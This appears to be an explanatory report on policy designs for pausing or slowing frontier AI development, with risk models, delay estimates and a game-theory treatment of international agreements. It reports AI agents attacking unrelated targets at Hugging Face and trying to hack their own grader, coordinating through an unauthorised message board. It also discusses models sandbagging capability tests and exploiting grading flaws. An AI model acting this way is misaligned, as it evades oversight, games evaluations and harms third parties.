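| 3 companies, 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 5 companies, 18 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 3 companies, 18 months, all fail together or not at all | 17% | 2.8% |

The last row matters because companies use similar methods and may share blind spots. If a flaw in those methods would make them all fail together, three companies are no more dangerous than one. The real situation is probably between the first row and the last. A regulator would have to estimate how much the risks overlap, and revise the limit whenever a company joined or left the frontier.

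A monthly limit also handles step risk badly. Suppose training a new model carries a 3 per cent risk in the first month and almost none in the next five. The average is half a per cent a month, but the first month exceeds a 1 per cent limit. If assessors apply the limit strictly, they forbid the step unless the company lowers the risk to 1 per cent, however long it prepares. If they average over six months, they allow the step even if the company has done nothing to make it safer. The AI Futures Project expects the early part of takeoff to be safer than the later part, so it would set the monthly maximum above the 1 per cent average. Without a separate limit on total risk, companies could then use the higher maximum every month and bring the total well above 40 per cent.

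The target is very high. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour of flight. A 1 per cent risk spread over a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, for an accident that could kill everyone. The group accepts this figure only because it assumes that other countries may not regulate, and it would adjust the limit depending on what China did.

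### Thresholds that shift resources

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would wait for evidence before slowing anything. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 recommendations they call "low-regret", meaning the recommendations should be worth following even if the worst fears prove exaggerated. In a summary for a wider audience, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they write that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support.

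Their thresholds for automated AI research work as if-then rules. A company can carry on as before until it crosses one, and should then shift resources to wider use or safety work. Even then, the aim is to redirect the industry rather than shrink it, and they also recommend that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America.

A regulator might, for example, set the threshold at a doubling of the speed at which a company improves its models with help from AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with such help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company at that level would be close to having to shift resources. The choice of threshold matters, since a regulator who had picked a threefold increase would see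 no reason to act yet.

This design interferes least with progress if the danger turns out to be distant. But it depends heavily on measurement, and a company close to a threshold would have an incentive to understate how much of its research was done by AI. The company could also train a model to do badly on tests of research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI to review the company's research for signs of such training.

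Fist and colleagues also want to prepare in case one country's thresholds are not enough. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

### Amodei's evaluators and speed limit

Two developments changed Dario Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first, he writes in his September essay, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network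 of hijacked computers.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and in October it agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices.

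Evaluators alone do not slow a company down, but every other design in this section relies on someone in their role. The arrangement is weakest while it is voluntary, because a company that can choose its evaluators and end their access has some power over what they are willing to report. Amodei therefore wants governments to require every frontier company to adopt it. His next step, common limits among companies in democratic countries, would also need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

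The November essay turns these ideas into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a newsletter article, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
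- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A waiting period would keep a much more capable new model out of AI research for a time.
- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth principle is the "speed limit". Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that runs without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to companies using AI for small parts of their research, as they have long done. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he suggests a much milder version of the nine-month rule, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could increase substantially.

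Anthropic has adopted a still milder form. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. It has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The section *Why governments and companies find it hard to stop* covers whether companies have slowed since September.

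Forecasters estimate that the waits would delay advanced AI by weeks or months. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day wait by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock compare this with Amodei's own hope of gaining "an extra year or two", whereas a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year.

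Lifland's projection may overstate the rule's effect, because it assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement, while Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could release a series of minor updates, none of them large enough to trigger the rule. The postponed training run has even less effect. Because research continues in the meantime, the resulting delay in Lifland's model is two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. But a postponement can make the next model safer without delaying later ones much, if the company uses the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei says that Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems during the postponement.

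In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the reasoning behind the plan more than its rules. He thinks Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense. He says Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but not that the same will be true of superintelligence.

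He also rejects Amodei's "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safety gains do not justify the acceleration. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, so the race to the top does not require Anthropic to lead on capabilities.

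This is a good objection to Anthropic's position at the frontier, but it mostly doesn't apply to the proposed law, because a legal waiting period would bind every frontier company, whether or not it chose to follow Anthropic's example. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws on frontier AI than Congress does, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

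Lifland supports the risk assessments, tests and evaluators, and thinks government should be able to block dangerous models. He differs from Amodei in wanting a pause and an international agreement, and he also disagrees with him over the last of the five principles. He would rather cap the compute for AI research than wait for a model to cross a capability threshold, for the reasons Westover gives against waiting until the last moment to stop.

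### When to start

The designs differ in timing as well as strictness. Amodei wants companies to slow down now, but thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He writes that models were so simple then that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models provide rich evidence of what can go wrong. The IFP thresholds have no set date and take effect only when automated research reaches a certain level.

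In August the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting aggressive pacing immediately would be clearly good and others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good, but all wanted to try a moderate version immediately. Larsen and Dean calculated their compute cap assuming a January 2027 start. Westover wants strict limits now, and thinks the Hugging Face attack and the companies' poor security already prove that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

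The argument for starting a pause late, which underlies Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later, is that time becomes more valuable as the systems researchers can study and use become more like the dangerous one. An early limit mostly lengthens the period before AI automates software engineering and adds less time afterwards, when extra months could do the most good. It may also use up some of a country's lead over its rivals.

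A late start, however, requires someone to recognise the moment and act on it. By the time experts agreed that AI had automated software engineering, it might have passed more dangerous milestones too. If takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, six months of argument would take up a third of it. Governments could also change their minds as the date approached. An early start gives officials and auditors practice while mistakes do little harm, and sets a precedent that makes later limits easier to impose. Westover adds that a company can show others it is serious by giving something up now, but not by promising to stop later.

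Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent, and that a year's pause would cut it by 5 percentage points now or by 20 near the end of takeoff. If the late pause has only a 40 per cent chance of happening, planning for it cuts the risk by 8 points on average, still more than the early pause does. The early pause is better only if that chance is below 25 per cent. But if practice now raised the chance of the late pause from 40 to 60 per cent, the practice alone would cut the risk by 4 points on average, nearly as much as a year's pause now.

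On these figures, the best course is a mild limit now and a strict one later, if the mild one makes the strict one more likely. This is close to what all members of the AI Futures Project could agree on in August. For an early trial, they favour requiring companies to spend 5 to 20 per cent of their compute on published safety research, which would do some good immediately and show which details companies need to keep secret. Amodei's 14-day wait can also serve as an early trial, and Lifland welcomes it partly as practice.

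### What each design does to the benefits of AI

None of the designs would interrupt a drug trial or take an existing model away from a doctor. They differ in how they treat new models, and so in how much they delay results in mathematics, software and other fields where the next model may soon help. Which part of the argument from progress matters most also depends on the design. Under a risk limit, it is the fourth premise, that the next model is safe enough, because a company that can show this may go ahead. A compute cap slows the next model even if it is safe, so its supporters have to argue that the time gained is worth the benefits delayed. The table's final column rates how much each design delays better general models while it is in force.

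| Design | Benefits that continue | Benefits delayed | Delay to better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short full stop | Every use of existing models, with more compute to serve customers | All new models from frontier companies, narrow scientific ones included unless exempt; results of the companies' own safety research | Complete, but brief |
| Minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for safety | Existing models, with more compute for customers; published safety research | Better general models; narrow ones too, if they must share the remaining 5% | Large |
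| 15% cap on capability research | Existing models, safety research and most narrow scientific models | Results that need a better general model; Larsen and Dean estimate a delay of about a year to the period of very rapid progress | Large |
| Nine-month rule | Existing models, and new ones as soon as they go on sale | Results that need models built with the newest AI's help | Small at first, larger as AI speeds up |
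| Limit of about 1% risk a month | Anything the assessors judge safe enough | Models without a convincing safety case, probably including superintelligence | Depends on the assessors |
| IFP thresholds | Everything until a threshold; after that, wider use and safety work | Part of what automated AI research would have added | None until a threshold, then uncertain |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Existing models, sales of new ones, and safety research with them | AI able to do most white-collar work, by about 3.5 to 5 months | Small |

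## How much safety a pause buys while computing power grows

Under most of the designs above, companies would keep making chips and opening data centres during the pause. Once the limits ended, developers could use all this compute for training, along with any methods researchers had devised in the meantime. Writers on AI call such unused compute or methods an overhang. Many opponents of a pause fear that an overhang would allow a sudden jump in capability, more dangerous than the steady progress that the pause interrupted.

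### Nora Belrose's objection

According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, one reason people give for not slowing AI down is that faster work now might make later progress smoother, which might matter more for safety than extra time. The AI researcher Nora Belrose set out the argument in detail in 2023. She expected governments to restrict training but not the development of better chips, because so many other industries use them. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a ten-year pause would leave developers with 16 times as much computing power for their money, and they could use it as soon as the pause ended.

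Belrose thought nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from jumps of this kind. When each system is only a little more capable than the last, researchers have time to notice its faults, and they can use the well-tested previous generation to help align it. A jump removes both advantages. Lifting the limits gradually would make the jump smaller, but she doubted governments would phase them out carefully. Even if they did, developers would gain hardware faster than if nobody had paused.

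Critics answered that nobody was proposing to stop and then remove every limit at once. They wanted a pause to lead into lasting international rules, which Belrose did not expect countries to agree on. She also put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 or 2 per cent. If that estimate is right, a pause can remove little risk, and even a small danger from the jump afterwards could outweigh the benefit.

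After a short pause, the size of the overhang would depend more on spending than on better chips. At the rate Belrose gives, chips would improve by about a third in a year. But companies also buy more chips, and the compute developers use to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or quadrupled every year. This growth might slow during a pause, because companies that could not train better models would have less reason to build data centres. They would still need some to serve their customers.

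### A laboratory with growing compute

Gan assumes the faster rate and tests what a pause would do to an imaginary AI laboratory. The story covers the takeoff period, which begins when AI fully automates software engineering. The laboratory divides its compute among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, which at full speed get 45, 50 and 5 per cent. After t months, its total compute is:

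K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. If x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, F grows at this rate:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the range, because more capable models speed up the research that produces their successors. Compute also grows eightfold in 18 months, so research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The laboratory takes 15 months to cover the first half of the range and three months to cover the second.

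Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. If s is the share of compute that goes to safety research, S grows at this rate:

dS/dt = a × 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

The productivity of safety research, a, equals 1 at the level that Gan fits to estimates by the AI Futures Project. At a = 1, a month of work with the usual 5 per cent of compute removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. If the laboratory gave safety research all its compute, 20 times the usual share, knowledge would grow only 2.7 times as fast. This is because half of the learning comes from watching models in use, which needs no compute of its own, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

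The hazard at any moment combines the state risk, h, with the step risk, k, and both rise with capability:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

At full speed, the hazard starts at about 0.5 per cent a month. By the end of the 18 months, it is high enough that a month at that level would carry a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe. The hazard over the 18 months adds up to H = 1.386, so the chance of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H), or 75 per cent.

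### Learning first, then following the old path

Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 4.9 per cent a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline reflects the fear that a rival would overtake the laboratory, which *How long a leader can pause before rivals catch up* covers. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be 57 times the cap. To bring that risk down to the cap, S would have to reach about 4.05 (the natural logarithm of 57). S can grow by at most 0.236 a month, even if all compute goes to safety research, so this would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so there may be time to keep both promises. If safety research were half as productive, the minimum would be more than 34 months, and no schedule could keep both.

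Gan's solution is for the laboratory to put all its compute into safety research for a year, leaving its models as they are, and then resume the development it had planned. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it then needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow the original path. Every advance arrives a year late, and the other seven eighths of the compute can go to safety research until the takeoff period ends.

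Both promises hold under this schedule as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the fitted level. At 69 per cent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. Gan compares this risk with the 75 per cent risk at full speed, but the 75 per cent figure assumes the full fitted productivity. The table compares several schedules at that productivity.

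| Schedule | Risk of catastrophe | Service value lost over five years | Service value lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 2% | 13% | All |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

The third schedule breaks the monthly cap, and the fourth has the smallest losses of any schedule of this kind that stays within it. The five-year losses look small because AI services grow so quickly that the first two years account for only about a fourteenth of the five-year value. Under the second schedule, customers get no AI services for 30 months, not even the models they already use. That is much harsher than the pause most campaigners want, and doctors and scientists who rely on existing models would have good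 reason to object.

A milder pause could still reduce the risk a lot in this scenario. Suppose the laboratory keeps serving customers as usual and moves only its capability compute to safety research for the first year. If it then follows its old path a year late, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent, although the hazard exceeds the cap near the end. The next table shows the results of Gan's equations for this pause at lower levels of productivity, with the full-speed risk held at 75 per cent. The last column shows a pause like the AI Futures Project's short full stop, in which all compute serves customers.

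| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a year with research compute moved to safety | Risk after a year with all compute serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 15% | 57% |
| Half | 38% | 67% |
| A quarter | 56% | 71% |
| A tenth | 68% | 74% |
| None | 76% | 76% |

A one-year delay can remove four fifths of the risk or slightly increase it. Even at the fitted productivity, a pause does much less good if the laboratory has no compute for safety research.

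### If the laboratory rushes afterwards

In both columns of the table, the laboratory keeps its research compute on the original path after the pause, which in practice would require a lasting legal limit. If it resumed spending half its compute on capability research, it would have four times the original amount and would at first advance twice as fast, the kind of jump that Belrose feared. A 12-month pause would then delay the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months. At the fitted productivity, the jump would raise the risk that remains after a pause with safety research from 15 to about 20 per cent, mainly because faster development leaves less time for safety work.

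If safety research teaches nothing, the effect of a pause depends on its date. Waiting prolongs the state risk of the current model, but faster progress afterwards reduces the state risk at later levels. For a 12-month pause, the change in total hazard is:

ΔH = 12 × h(F) − (hazard avoided by going faster afterwards)

A pause at the start adds only 0.028 of hazard, because the first model is nearly harmless, and avoids 0.201, so it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Later pauses avoid about the same amount of hazard but add more, because waiting becomes more dangerous as the models improve. The hazard added equals the hazard avoided for a pause that begins near month 12.8 of the 18, and a pause that begins later raises the risk.

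The late pause that Bostrom favours depends more on safety research succeeding than an early pause does. If the research fails, an early pause does little harm, but a late one leaves people exposed to a dangerous system for an extra year.

Gan assumes that a step carries the same risk whether the laboratory takes it in a month or a week. People who worry about an overhang doubt this. If doubling the pace also doubled the risk of each step, Gan's equations imply that a pause at the start in which nobody learned anything would raise the total risk by about 2.6 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The pause would leave the total risk unchanged if doubling the pace made each step about 57 per cent riskier.

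If safety research has the fitted productivity, however, the pause would still cut the total risk from 75 to about 24 per cent, even if doubling the pace doubled the risk of each step. An overhang is therefore a strong objection to an early pause only for someone who also expects little from safety research or thinks speed is much more dangerous than assumed here.

Gan models compute in more detail than research methods. In the equations, research speed depends on compute and the current model, so ideas that people have during a pause do not accumulate. In reality, people would write papers and find more efficient ways to train models, and some safety work would also make models more capable. If a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, Gan finds that a year's pause followed by a return to the usual research share lowers the risk by 49 percentage points, compared with 55 in the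 main scenario. But if better methods let a laboratory do more with the same compute, limiting it to an eighth of its compute would no longer keep it on its old path.

### Judgments behind the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the AI Futures Project, which also estimates that a direct limit on risk would lower it to about 40 per cent. None of these risks has been measured. Gan treats the limit as a year's pause with compute held constant, then chooses the productivity that makes such a pause cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The figure of 8.3 per cent a month therefore comes from the AI Futures Project's belief about how much its own proposal would help. The equations show what follows from this belief, but citing the fall from 75 to 8 per cent as evidence that pauses work is circular.

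Other forecasters are less pessimistic. Gan notes that the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. A pause reduces the risk by fewer percentage points if the risk starts lower. The year-long pause that cuts a 75 per cent risk to 15 per cent would cut a 5 per cent risk to about 0.6 per cent, a reduction of less than five percentage points.

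Gan tries ten versions of the model, in which safety research is more or less productive, safety knowledge fades, or the danger continues after the takeoff period. In all ten, a year's pause that moves research compute to safety lowers the risk, by between 21 and 68 percentage points. A cap on the monthly hazard is less reliable, and in the worst versions it raises the total risk by about 24 points. When safety research is weak, a laboratory can stay under the cap only by advancing very slowly, and a moderate hazard that lasts for years can add up to more than a high one that lasts for weeks. If safety research were a quarter as productive as the fitted value, the main scenario's cap would cause a 52-month delay.

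### "Pause to do what?"

The attack on Hugging Face persuaded Senator Bernie Sanders that AI development should stop immediately. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), Sanders quotes messages in which OpenAI's agents urged each other to "obey collective" and to sacrifice themselves. Roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 then took part in the attack, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Sanders also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations.

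Sanders had cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who objected that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover. "Pause to do what?" he asked. Patel would support a pause just before AI began to improve itself very rapidly, if people used it to make sure that the AIs involved were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors. He also warned that computing infrastructure would keep building up during a pause.

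Gan's results cannot settle this dispute because the earliest pause Gan considers begins when AI has fully automated software engineering, which the AI Futures Project expects between 2027 and 2030. Sanders's pause would begin earlier, with models that are less useful for research. If it also ended before software engineering was fully automated, developers might enter the most dangerous period with more compute and little new knowledge. That risk is a good reason to ask for a plan before pausing, but Patel's question has answers.

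In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano wants companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Security engineers can do much of the work of protecting these secrets and weights with the models they already have.

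Alignment is harder to plan for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, and wants the pause to last until both security and alignment are ready. Christiano expects better grading of models, and fixes to stop them exploiting flaws in the grading, to help for the next few generations. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves during the period of rapid self-improvement.

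If he is right, a pause at today's level could make companies more secure and the next few models safer, but the decisive research might need AI that does not exist yet. That supports Patel's preference for a later pause, but not skipping the early one, because a company that cannot protect its models may be unable to carry out the later pause.

Several shorter waits might serve both purposes. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that people need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. It adds that AI can help a lot with alignment research, so each stage would give researchers better tools for the next wait. Each wait would also have a clear purpose and a natural end, unlike an open-ended halt.

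### How productive safety research is

Dario Amodei says that when people proposed slowing down in earlier years, the question was always what they would do with the extra time. Belrose argued similarly in 2023 that alignment researchers had achieved very little before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, because they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and worked on theory and toy experiments instead. She expected a pause at the level of GPT-4 to bring another such period, in which plausible but false ideas would take hold because nobody could test them.

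Her objection is weaker now, because researchers have much more to study. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July supports him, since it gave investigators about 70,000 messages showing how a large group of agents came to cooperate in an attack. If development paused today, researchers could learn a good deal from models with these faults without building anything more capable.

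Having more to study does not show how quickly research reduces the risk. Gan reads Amodei as arguing that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones, and finds this encouraging but "not a number a regulator can rely on". According to Gan, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Companies can count what their staff produce, such as the 18,000 security problems that Anthropic says it fixed. To estimate how much those fixes lowered the chance of catastrophe, they would need to know how much danger each problem added.

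Amodei believes that one or two extra years spent advancing alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the necessary research to take many years even with AI's help, and calls the companies' plans for using AI in it "nebulous". Gan's equations show how a single unknown number, research productivity, could produce such a disagreement. Suppose the aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 20 per cent with a pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which research compute goes to safety. The pause would have to last about ten months at the fitted productivity, and about eleven and a half years at a tenth of it.

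The safety gained from a pause also depends on whether what researchers learn from one model still applies to a much stronger one. In the main scenario, safety knowledge never loses its value. If half of it became useless by the end of the takeoff period, the risk remaining after the year-long pause would be about 31 per cent instead of 15 per cent.

Fading knowledge is also a reason to pause later, especially if stronger models make safety research more productive. But when Gan assumes that half the knowledge fades and research becomes three times as productive, waiting until the best time to pause, about nine months in, lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent. In these examples, the date of the pause matters much less than how well the knowledge lasts. Researchers can begin to study how well it lasts without building a new model, by developing a safety technique on an older model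 and checking whether it still works on the most capable one they have.

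## How long a leader can pause before rivals catch up

A leader that pauses stays ahead for a while. How long depends on the size of its lead, how fast a rival advances through its own research, and how much the rival relies on copying. Gan's regulator allows at most 12 months of delay, because a rival might otherwise overtake the laboratory. Opponents of a pause raise the same concern when they argue that others will not stop if we do.

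### What a lead is worth

Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one unit of capability a month, and the follower is six units, or six months, behind. If the follower does all its own research, it catches up six months after the leader stops. If it gains only 0.2 units a month through its own research and the rest by copying the leader, it takes about 12 months. It can copy only what the leader has already done, so copying adds less as the gap closes, and the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own slow research.

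Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the general rule. If G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches up after:

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

The table applies this formula to a follower that was keeping pace until the leader stopped.

| Lead | Follower copies nothing | Half its progress is copying | 80% is copying | 90% is copying |
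|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 months | 5.5 months | 8.0 months | 10.2 months |
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months | 15.4 months |
| 8 months | 8.0 months | 11.1 months | 16.1 months | 20.5 months |

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Under Gan's formula, both estimates can hold only if copying accounts for 94 per cent of China's progress with a four-month lead, 80 per cent with a six-month lead, or 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

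Nobody has measured what share of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying. If it is only half, a six-month lead allows a pause of about eight months. Gan's paper uses the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate as an input, so it does not confirm that estimate.

### The gap at the end of 2026

Public rankings are consistent with an American lead over China of some months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the best American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The real lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. It may also be shorter, because Alibaba has not released the weights of its newest model, Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the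 models of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Chip controls slow the follower's own research. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, but since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If the loss halved the speed of the follower's own research in the example above, catching up would take about 16 and a half months instead of 12. But Moonshot is only one company, and smuggled chips would weaken the effect.

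Slowing the copying may matter more than slowing the follower's own research. In Gan's full simulation, which starts from a catch-up time of 12 months, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, while halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months. Gan does not estimate how hard either would be. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China could obtain superhuman AI as soon as an American company builds it. If companies used a pause to improve their security, the United States could therefore have a longer lead when it mattered most. China would also have fewer new models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal during the pause.

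### A company, a country or everyone

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who stops. The table combines his descriptions of these pauses with the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long they could last.

| Who stops | How long the pause can last | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company, using up its lead | A few months at present | A competitor catches up |
| All companies in one country, by government order | About a year before a foreign rival draws level, if the country is the United States | The rival catches up, or the government changes its mind |
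| All countries, by agreement | Years, perhaps decades | Cheating, a dispute, or a joint decision to resume |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends on its own. It is also the shortest kind of pause, since the company has to stay ahead of domestic rivals as well as China. He also thinks it is unclear who is ahead now. If the case for extra precautions were very strong, the nearest competitor might agree to pause too. But as more companies reached the same level, one of them would eventually continue development.

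A national moratorium removes this problem at home, so only the lead over other countries matters. One danger is that if the government exempted national security work, development could move into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. Bostrom also thinks officials who impose a moratorium for practical reasons can lift it more easily than politicians who impose one because of a mass movement against superintelligence.

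An international prohibition can last longest because, if everyone obeys it, no rival is catching up. Bostrom also describes a modest version for a close race between the United States and China. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while they worked on critical safety problems, and inspectors would confirm that the biggest AI data centres were idle.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

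Gan estimates how each course would change the risk of catastrophe in the same scenario, but with a foreign follower also racing. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying, and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Its accidents raise the risk for the world from 75 to 80 per cent.

The leader can stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it moves its research compute to safety during that year, the global risk falls to 29 per cent. If both countries stop for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27 per cent. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer than 12 months. After a shared pause of 24 months the risk is 7 per cent, and after 36 months it is 2.3 per cent.

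These low figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because it can then defend against the other's AI. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk is 79 per cent after a 24-month shared pause and 94 per cent after a 12-month pause by the leader alone. In that case, if the follower adopted half of what the leader learned from safety research, the risk after the leader's pause would fall to 47 per cent. All these results also depend on the fitted productivity of safety research, so they are better for comparing courses of action than for predicting what would happen.

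A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's scenario takes less than 1 per cent of its compute. But a leader that only just stays ahead has no time to react if the follower speeds up. The long delay also gives the follower's less safe models more time to cause a disaster, so the global risk is still 72 per cent.

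Some domestic rules even make the world less safe in this scenario. A cap on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's own AI to 65 per cent, but with a rival racing it raises the global risk from 80 per cent to 97 per cent. A rule that only older models may help with AI research lowers the risk from the leader's AI to 68 per cent but raises the global risk to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when the follower can come close behind with a very capable and poorly controlled system. Spending a constant 5 per cent of compute on capability research and 25 per cent on safety lowers the global risk to 41 per cent. Slowing the later stages most, as the AI Futures Project would ideally like, may therefore suit an international agreement better than a country acting alone.

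### Why an agreement has a deadline

Gan uses a game to study whether two governments would keep an agreement. Each government can pause or secretly advance, and both have the same payoffs, which Gan invents for illustration.

| | Other country pauses | Other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Whatever the other country does, a government does better by advancing, so without checks both advance and get 1.0 each. Both would prefer to pause together and get 2.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

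Monitoring can deter cheating. If inspectors expose a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0, which is 1.5 less than the 2.5 it would get by keeping the agreement. If the cheater succeeds, it gets 0.7 more than by keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches about 32 per cent.

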